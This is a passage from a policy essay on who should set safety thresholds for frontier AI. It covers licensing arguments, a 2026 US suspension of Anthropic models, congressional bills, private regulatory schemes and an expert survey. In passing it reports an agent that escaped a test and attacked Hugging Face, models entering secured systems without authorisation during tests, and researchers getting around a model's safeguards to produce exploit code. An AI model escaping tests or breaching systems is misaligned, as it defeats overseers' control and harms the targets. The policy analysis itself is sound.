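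The difference between permission and an emergency power matters most when officials are short of time. Suppose developers finish 20 models a year and an agency can examine ten. If the law requires permission, the other ten are delayed, along with any benefits they would bring. If the agency has only an emergency power, the other ten reach the public without an official examining them.

### The argument for requiring permission

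*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, was an early statement of the licensing idea. Some of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The group argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They called self-regulation an important first step, but thought governments would have to help create safety standards and make companies follow them. Registration and reporting would let regulators know which models were being developed. They considered enforcing the standards by letting a supervisory authority penalise companies, or by requiring a licence.

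The case for a licence can be put in four steps:

1. Anyone who imposes a grave risk on other people needs permission from an authority that answers to them.
2. Only a government can bind every developer.
3. Some of the possible harms are irreversible, so nobody can put them right afterwards.
4. Therefore developers should need a government's permission before they release a dangerous model.

Most people accept the first premise for reactors and airliners. The premise depends on the word "grave", since everyone imposes small risks on others, for example by going to work with a cold. Somebody has to decide which risks count as grave before the first licence application arrives. The premise also raises an awkward question about foreigners, because an American agency answers to Americans but an epidemic would spread to other countries.

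The second premise is true within one country. The White House accord does not bind companies that did not sign it, whereas a statute would apply even to start-ups founded later. But Congress cannot license a laboratory in Beijing, and no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

That last problem is also the best support for the third premise. A company can within hours switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't do so once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A government might therefore require permission to publish weights and rely on an emergency power for everything else. This would be too lenient if a single conversation could give an attacker what they needed, because the attacker would still have the information after the model was switched off.

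The argument for licensing applies to more than release. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test, so a licence that applied only to products would not have covered it. Even a government that also licensed training could judge applicants against thresholds that the companies had written. The argument supports giving the government a right to refuse a licence, but it does not settle whether the government should also decide how much risk is tolerable.

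### The summer of 2026

The United States tried several of these powers within a month. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The draft had asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that the industry objected to the delay and that the final version cut the period to 30 days.

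Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials make that assessment through a classified process. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section covering it authorises mandatory licensing.

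So the government would set a threshold only for hacking, and the public might never learn what it was. Crossing it would have no mandatory consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

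On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report.

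On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the only evidence came verbally. It argued that if a narrow way around the safeguards were reason enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release one.

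The legal basis for the order was new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. It had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said for years in published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it that authority, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

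The executive order's promise about licensing was narrower than it sounded, because it limited only what officials could do under one section of the order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reports that access would go to 20 partners at first, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. When OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June, it said it had agreed to the government's request, planned to make the model generally available within weeks,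 and did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

That same day the Commerce Department allowed a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research.

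Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of an attack. If so, the government had shut down Fable 5 for 18 days over abilities that anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, and officials may have known something they did not disclose. But people outside the government could not judge, because officials published neither their evidence nor the limit they thought Fable had exceeded.

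Afterwards the companies began to write that limit themselves. Anthropic said that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their scale would rate a way around a model's safeguards by four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it needs
- how easily people can find it

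The government had used its power to stop a model, and industry was now proposing when it should do so.

### Licensing without published requirements

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued in late June that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory licensing in practice. He added in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence. He begins with a note that the views are not OpenAI's, which suggests a connection to one of the companies affected. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, also thinks the administration's steps amounted to a licensing system.

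Ball is literally right about Anthropic, since the Commerce Department's letter required a licence. OpenAI's case is less clear. Fortune (2026) notes that the company called its limits voluntary, and no law obliged it to accept them. But the government's request came less than two weeks after it had forced a competitor's best models offline, and a company in that position might reasonably doubt that it could refuse.

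His complaint about the missing requirements is also valid. An aircraft manufacturer knows the limit on catastrophic failures before it designs a plane, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a figure or test to aim for. This weakens the claim that the government acted as an accountable authority. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, answers to an elected president, but voters can hardly judge a decision when they cannot see the reasons for it.

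Ball overstated the case when he predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard. The government let Fable 5 return on 30 June without publishing one, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made its promises. The process that month looks more like a negotiation, in which each developer learned what the government wanted by making offers until it agreed. That can work quickly for a company with Anthropic's lawyers and contacts, but a small developer would probably find it much harder.

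The department could have published a rule even under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could have listed the technical features that concerned it in an export-rule category meant for new technologies. Every developer would then have known the threshold and could have criticised it.

### Objections to a licensing authority

A frontier model can write poetry, find software flaws and help design a virus. No single agency has expertise in all of these areas, and one with authority over all of them would have influence over much of the economy. Governments can instead limit licensing to a few dangers. The June order covers hacking, which fits the NSA's expertise, but a model could be highly capable in biology and never count as a covered model. A narrow licence is easier to administer, but it leaves companies to set more of the thresholds.

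**Expertise.** Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. Officials had hired a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee to run CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and dismissed him within days. CAISI's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the spring crisis over AI hacking. Another administration could pay for better staff, but even well-informed people write bad rules for a technology this new. Amodei says that a fixed list of safety requirements can direct 95% of the effort to items that hardly matter and omit some of the largest risks. He bases this on Anthropic's experience with its own policy, which is easier to correct than a statute.

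A regulator becomes captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. It may write weak rules, or strict ones that only the largest companies can afford. The calls to Trump in May and the shorter review that followed are at least consistent with the kind of capture that weakens rules. Anthropic's promise to lend staff and computing power to official testers would ease the shortage of expertise, but it would also make the testers more dependent on a company they test. A licensing power can also tempt companies to report their rivals. Findings by researchers at Amazon, which sells its own AI models, led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's. Amazon may have acted from good motives, and it helped Anthropic review the evidence, but a less scrupulous company could use the same method to get a competitor's model withdrawn.

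**Favouritism.** In March the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Three months later another department shut down Anthropic's newest models over abilities that, Anthropic said, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had. The limits soon placed on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 weaken the suspicion of favouritism, though OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. The objection doesn't depend on proof of bias in June. When officials can stop a model without stating a rule, a company that has quarrelled with the president cannot know whether it is being punished, and its rivals have a reason to stay on good terms with him.

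Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If rivals need six months, a 30-day review uses up about a sixth of the lead, and a 90-day review about half. Delaying a release also affects safety, because developers learn how people get around safeguards partly by watching them try after release. Ball also fears that a slow system would leave the best models in the hands of a few powerful organisations. The government took only three days to stop Fable 5, but it was slow to write a standard that would have made quick approvals possible.

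American officials worry that licensing would help Chinese developers overtake American ones. Trump withdrew the earlier version of the June order amid concerns about competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Anthropic's tests give some support to the worry. One of the models that could reproduce the attack was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the attack was still possible after Fable 5 was withdrawn. An American licence does the most good when American models are ahead, because nobody can then get the same help elsewhere, but that is also when a company has the most to lose by waiting. Amodei would address this partly by denying China advanced chips and coordinating safety rules among democracies, but neither measure would make a Chinese laboratory follow American thresholds.

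### China's approval system

Chinese developers already need something close to permission to launch. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Companies generally wait to launch until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, accepts their filing. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

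China's requirements are public, and some are numerical. A 2024 technical standard required companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A Chinese developer therefore had a clearer idea of what its government wanted than Anthropic had in June 2026.

But these are mainly thresholds for speech. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. Counting refusals does little to measure how much a model would help a skilled team build a weapon. The measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could use a dangerous model internally without filing it.

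China's experience weakens the claim that requiring approval before release must cripple an industry, because Chinese companies have kept producing strong models under that requirement, though they might have done better without it. It also illustrates why some people distrust licensing, since state bodies choose the threshold and have used that power largely to control what citizens can read.

### The proposals in Washington

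Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block models, but not in the form it encountered in June. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that month with a legislative proposal on testing, proposes a system based on the aviation regulator. Outside experts would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that presented "unacceptable risks", but only for those four dangers. The law would also have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

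Amodei doesn't say how much risk is unacceptable. Under the proposal, the government would decide that after seeing the test results, so companies, including his own, would no longer set the final threshold. Anthropic also plans to spend substantial sums promoting the proposal. A sceptic might reply that a company able to pay for the testing has less to fear from it than a smaller rival does. The compute threshold therefore deserves close attention, because it determines who has to pay.

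#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of the bills. Its text is dated 22 July 2026. Some accounts place the bill in June, perhaps because Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act that month. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* dates the draft to 4 June.

In ordinary times, developers would still choose their own thresholds. Each large developer would publish a framework stating its thresholds, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The largest developers would also have to convince government-licensed independent assessors that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

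This is a rule about how much risk to tolerate, though it contains no number. Roughly,

highest permitted chance of disaster = expected benefits ÷ harm if the disaster happens.

For the earlier example of a model that brought society $12 billion in benefits, this gives the same limit of about 1 in 830. If the benefits were $120 billion, the limit would rise to 1 in 83. The test has no upper limit on risk like the one British safety regulators use, which benefits cannot normally override. Like other cost-benefit tests, it also does not account for who gains and who bears the risk.

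The Commerce Secretary might still stop such a model under the bill's emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition is looser than that phrase suggests, because it includes any "present" catastrophic risk, and the bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, so the risk need only be foreseeable and material. A Secretary might argue that several models already on sale meet this definition. The threshold in an emergency would therefore largely depend on what one official considered material.

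The bill limits that official mainly through procedure. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, see the evidence, and require the Secretary to show that the evidence was adequate. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. These rules address most of Anthropic's complaints about June, but they would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. The suspension lasted only 18 days, and courts could review only constitutional claims until an order became final.

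The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Anthropic received would be unenforceable if it rested on that ground. A determined administration might still cite another ground, such as keeping technology from foreign spies.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If smaller models became dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to bring them under the law.

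#### The Senate draft and the Sanders-Casar bill

In September three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. Companies would first judge what care required, the government could overrule them before release, and a company could challenge the block in federal court. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says that the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have. Without a text, nobody can tell what standard the judges would apply.

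Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to set the threshold itself. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria in the bill's definition of superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Today's models already speed up AI research to some degree, and several have entered secured systems without authorisation during tests. Which models the ban would cover therefore depends largely on how strong each ability must be and whether a model must have all of them. The bill's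 threshold would be the most democratic, since elected legislators would vote on it, but they would be writing technical definitions into law that they might soon need to change.

| Proposal | What the government could do | Who would set the threshold | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | Require outside tests and block release | The government, using the test results | A company's proposal |
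| FRONTIER Act | Register developers, require audits and assessments, suspend models in an emergency | Developers, within federal minimum requirements; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate draft | Enforce a duty of care and block release | Developers first, then the government and the courts | Not passed; negotiators had published no text by mid-September |
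| Sanders-Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Congress, and later perhaps a new agency | Introduced in both chambers; not passed |

Other members of Congress want narrower powers. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophes. This would be of little use against irreversible catastrophes, because the order would come after the harm had begun. Senator Mark Warner's proposals would create the first federal requirement to give officials access to frontier models before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

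Any bill that fails to pass by early January will lapse with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

#### The dispute over state laws

Congress must also decide whether a federal law should replace the state laws that make developers publish their frameworks. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which covers the earlier draft, reports that supporters of a single federal standard argue that consistent rules help innovation. A developer trains one model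 for the whole country and would prefer not to follow different rules for it in each state.

The drawback is that a weak federal law would also prevent stronger state laws. The July text would bar states from requiring their own approval before a release, while leaving developers to choose their thresholds in ordinary times. It is less clear whether a state could still prohibit models that create an unreasonable risk, as New York's legislature first tried to do.

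Trahan now wants federal law to override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him. Under her version, a state that thought the federal government allowed too much risk could set a stricter limit. Developers would then have to decide whether to meet that limit everywhere or keep their newest models out of that state.

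## Private regulators working under public authority

Governments have a better claim than companies to decide how much danger the public should bear, but they are short of people who understand frontier models. One compromise is for a government to decide which harms count and how much risk is tolerable, and to approve private regulators to write or apply the detailed rules. Those regulators would decide what to measure and whether a model had crossed the threshold.

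### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out a detailed version of this idea. Gillian Hadfield was then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, so both had ties to companies that such a scheme might regulate. They argue that officials lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into rules, and have therefore left the details to standards organisations such as ISO. Most of the experts on ISO's committees work for companies that will use the standards, and the public has to pay to read them; Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of the AI standards. They think this system works for screw threads but not for questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination.

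Their alternative has five steps:

1. The government states the outcome it requires, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, and must show that their methods would achieve the outcome.
3. The government makes every developer buy the services of a licensed regulator. Developers can choose their regulator and switch to another.
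4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them, and may fine them if the government has authorised it to.
5. The government checks the results, and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that doesn't deliver the outcome.

All the regulators must achieve the same outcome, so in theory they compete only on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract money and engineers to developing better ways of checking AI, which they think governments are bad at. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries and apply each country's limit, so governments would not have to agree on a common one first.

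### Two regulators and one limit

The invented society from earlier allows each developer's model to raise an attacker's chance of killing 1,000 people in an attack by up to 1 in a million. Suppose two licensed regulators, North and South, propose different capability thresholds to meet this limit.

North tests models with their safeguards switched off and forbids the release of any that would add more than 1 in a million. South allows models that would add up to 100 in a million without safeguards, as long as their filters stop at least 99% of attackers. For the most dangerous model that South allows,

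100 in a million × 1% = 1 in a million.

Both regulators meet the limit in theory. A developer that wants to publish its model's weights would need North, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters. A developer running a powerful medical model on its own servers would prefer South. The government can set one limit without choosing between the two methods.

Suppose the filters South approves actually stop only 95% of attackers. Each model could then add 5 in a million, five times the limit. If all five developers chose South and attackers made 20 attempts a year, the yearly chance of a successful attack would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. There would still be a 99.5% chance of no successful attack in ten years, and without one South would appear to deserve its licence.

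This is a serious weakness when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. Cars crash often enough for a government to compare regulators by their accident rates, but for epidemics it would have to check something more common than the disaster. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could test a drone regulator's procedures by trying to hack the drones' algorithms or data. Officials could test South's filters in the same way. In 1,000 trial attacks, about 50 would get through instead of the expected ten. But they would find it much harder to check South's estimate of how much a model helps an attacker who gets through, because that would take much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

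### The Hassabis plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body for frontier AI. (He is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by American brokers' membership fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who work in securities, and monitors the markets for manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

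The new body would need enough money to hire leading researchers and run large tests. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to TechCentral, the experts would have a majority.

The body would choose benchmarks and the scores at which a model counts as "frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share such models for up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and signs of deception. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on matters of national security. Once its procedure had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis suggests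 updating the tests about every three months. The body would initially consult the companies about the tests but should later write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis doesn't say how much risk a model could pose and still pass, or who would decide when the procedure was ready to become compulsory. Hadfield and Clark's scheme requires the government to state the outcome it wants, but under Hassabis's proposal the government might only supervise a body that chose its own outcome. A federal agency could still insist on a risk limit if it had power over the body's rules, as the SEC does over FINRA, whose rule changes generally need SEC approval.

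The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point. Amodei is open to private testers but still wants the government itself to be able to block a release. The plan would have helped Anthropic in June, because the company would have known which tests Fable 5 had to pass. But TechCentral points out that the plan would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so officials could still shut down a model that had passed.

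### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have CAISI test models, without the power to block a release, and would use private firms mainly as auditors. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. Developers would have to submit their most capable models before release, but could release them anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. A shortage of staff or equipment at CAISI would therefore weaken the requirement.

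Under OpenAI's blueprint, each large developer would write its own safety framework and explain why any remaining risks were acceptable. Once a year, it would pay an independent firm to check whether it had followed the framework and met other safety requirements. Khan notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", and that the audit would not show whether a developer had left important facts out of its public reports. The blueprint lets the developer choose the threshold, although OpenAI writes that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules".

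OpenAI proposes that developers remain liable for severe harms, without a blanket exemption. A company that ignored CAISI's advice might find its decision hard to defend in court. But the blueprint gives liability only as a general principle, which legislators would have to turn into a workable rule. OpenAI also proposes overriding state laws, but Khan warns against doing so before CAISI has the tests it needs. Otherwise, developers might for a time face neither effective state rules nor effective federal ones.

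### Verification organisations

Several states are trying a voluntary scheme similar to the regulatory market. The state sets safety goals, and competing private groups, called independent verification organisations, develop technical criteria and check AI products against them. A company whose product passes gets a seal of approval and evidence it can use if it is sued. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the model, describes it this way in its account of Connecticut's pilot programme. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April, and Connecticut's legislature passed the pilot in May.

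California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, after legislators removed its strongest provisions. Under one draft, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to LegiPlex. Another would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither provision. A state agency will approve verifiers based on their expertise, methods and independence, but the law doesn't require it to set a tolerable level of risk. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

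From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an independent auditor check every year whether they followed their own safety plans. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the state has no licence or register for these auditors. Accounting firms know how to audit a company but have little experience with frontier models. Specialist laboratories understand the models, but many have research relationships with the developers they would examine. California may avoid part of this problem because a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

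| Proposal | Who sets the threshold | Who pays | Who can stop a release | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government sets the outcome; licensed regulators set the detailed limits | Developers | The regulator, if the government gives it that power | Through elected government |
| Hassabis plan | The standards body, under federal oversight | Mostly industry | At first nobody; later the standards body | No seat for ordinary citizens |
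| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Developers pay for audits; CAISI is a public agency | Neither CAISI nor the auditor | Through elected government |
| California's SB 813 | The developer; verifiers choose what to measure | Developers that take part | Nobody | The agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups |

SB 813 also requires working groups on standards, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It doesn't reserve a place for anyone else.

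### What existed in early December 2026

Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be working before the end of the year. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

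Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning a body of their own. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unknown. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the earlier government plan, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The planned authority copies FINRA's structure but has no public agency overseeing it, so it would be a form of self-governance.

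The companies that signed the White House accord also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. They would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). These standards would have a public regulator's backing, but they would presumably apply only to companies that chose to list on that exchange.

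California's agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require assessments by licensed private bodies. None of these arrangements yet gives a private body public authority over a frontier developer's thresholds.

### Shopping for a lenient regulator

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and paid credit rating agencies to grade the packages. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for leniency came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects AI developers to shop around for lenient verifiers in the same way.

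The same incentives could apply to a regulator of frontier AI. Suppose it earns $10 million a year from a developer, and there is a 50% chance that the developer will leave if the regulator fails its new model. Being strict costs the regulator an expected $5 million in the first year alone. Suppose also that the regulator would lose a licence worth $200 million if the government caught it passing a model it should have failed, and that the chance of being caught is 1%. Being lenient costs it an expected $2 million, so a regulator that cared only about money would pass the model. The government could reverse this incentive by raising the chance of detection above 2.5%, which would require more inspectors.

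Hadfield and Clark blame the rating agencies' failures on weak oversight. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them. Hadfield and Clark want governments to monitor private regulators' results and credibly threaten to revoke their licences. They expect rival regulators to help by exposing one another's cheating. They also argue that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies.

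That last argument doesn't work for frontier AI. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that the government might assess them faster and more independently than private regulators would. With so few clients, each regulator would also be desperate to keep them. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition could fail in an industry with only two or three companies. Their scheme looks more promising for the thousands of businesses that use AI in banking or hiring, where harms are also frequent enough to measure.

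Having few regulators also makes it harder to punish them. If the government revoked South's licence, North would have a monopoly. Scholl says governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. He cites the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, who paid a fine of just $745,000.

One safeguard is to assign developers to regulators at random, so that developers cannot choose their own. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. A government could keep some competition by assigning more developers to the regulators whose methods did best in its own trials. Regulators would then compete to impress the government rather than their clients, but officials would again have to tell a good method from a bad one.

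### Whether industry's money decides the outcome

With a single body like FINRA, companies can't shop around for a lenient regulator. Brokers fund FINRA but can't switch to a rival, and the power to leave probably matters more than who pays. SB 813 forbids verifiers to accept payment that depends on the result, which prevents the crudest bargains, but a verifier could still fear losing next year's contract. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers would give no single company that leverage.

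FINRA's record is mixed. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time, so industry funding doesn't stop it from punishing a prominent member. But in 2009 a committee of its board found that FINRA and its predecessor had missed warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars. They missed them partly because staff doubted whether the certificates he sold were securities and so within their authority. An AI body with a fixed list of dangers could similarly overlook one that isn't clearly on the list. The publicly funded SEC did no better with Stanford, as its inspector general found that some of its staff had suspected him since 1997.

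Companies could influence an AI standards body in other ways. Under the Hassabis plan, they would help develop the first tests, and the body would compete with them for researchers. While participation remained voluntary, a developer that disliked the body's findings could stop sharing its models.

### Whether a voluntary standard can bind

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary standards work. TechCentral quotes him as saying that "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He argues that the international bodies that set banking and anti-money-laundering rules succeeded because ignoring them carried real penalties. Hassabis hopes that the prestige of being a "frontier lab" will attract developers. That prestige may persuade a company to submit a model for testing, but probably not to cancel a release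 worth billions.

Courts and customers can put some pressure on developers to follow a voluntary standard. A jury might see a developer that refused an audit as careless, and a hospital might buy only verified models. The presumption of reasonable care that California dropped would have given developers a much stronger reason to take part. It would also have made lenient verifiers more harmful, because a victim would have struggled to win a case against a developer that should not have been certified. Scholl doubts that customers will apply enough pressure, since some may prefer a lightly checked model with more features and would not bear most of the harm from a disaster.

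In its later stage, the Hassabis plan would make testing compulsory for any developer that wanted to sell in the United States, including Chinese developers. TechCentral, a South African outlet, notes that the testing body would also decide which models reach African markets, though the plan gives no African government a say in it.

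## What experts and the public say about who should decide

In autumn 2024, about 20 months before the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline, Schuett and colleagues asked experts who should set safety thresholds. The experts mostly rejected leaving the job to companies alone and were lukewarm about leaving it to governments alone. Newer polls of the American public also find little support for companies deciding alone, but how large a role people would give industry depends heavily on the question.

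### The expert survey

The researchers invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part, and published the results in August 2025. The survey contained 98 statements, which participants rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 people responded to each of the five statements about who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
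| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | +1.08 |

The first two scores were the lowest in the whole survey. The second weighs against the earlier suggestion by Koessler and colleagues that companies should choose the tolerable risk until regulators do. However, the statement included the word "solely", so a respondent who wanted companies to act now with outside advice had a reason to disagree with it.

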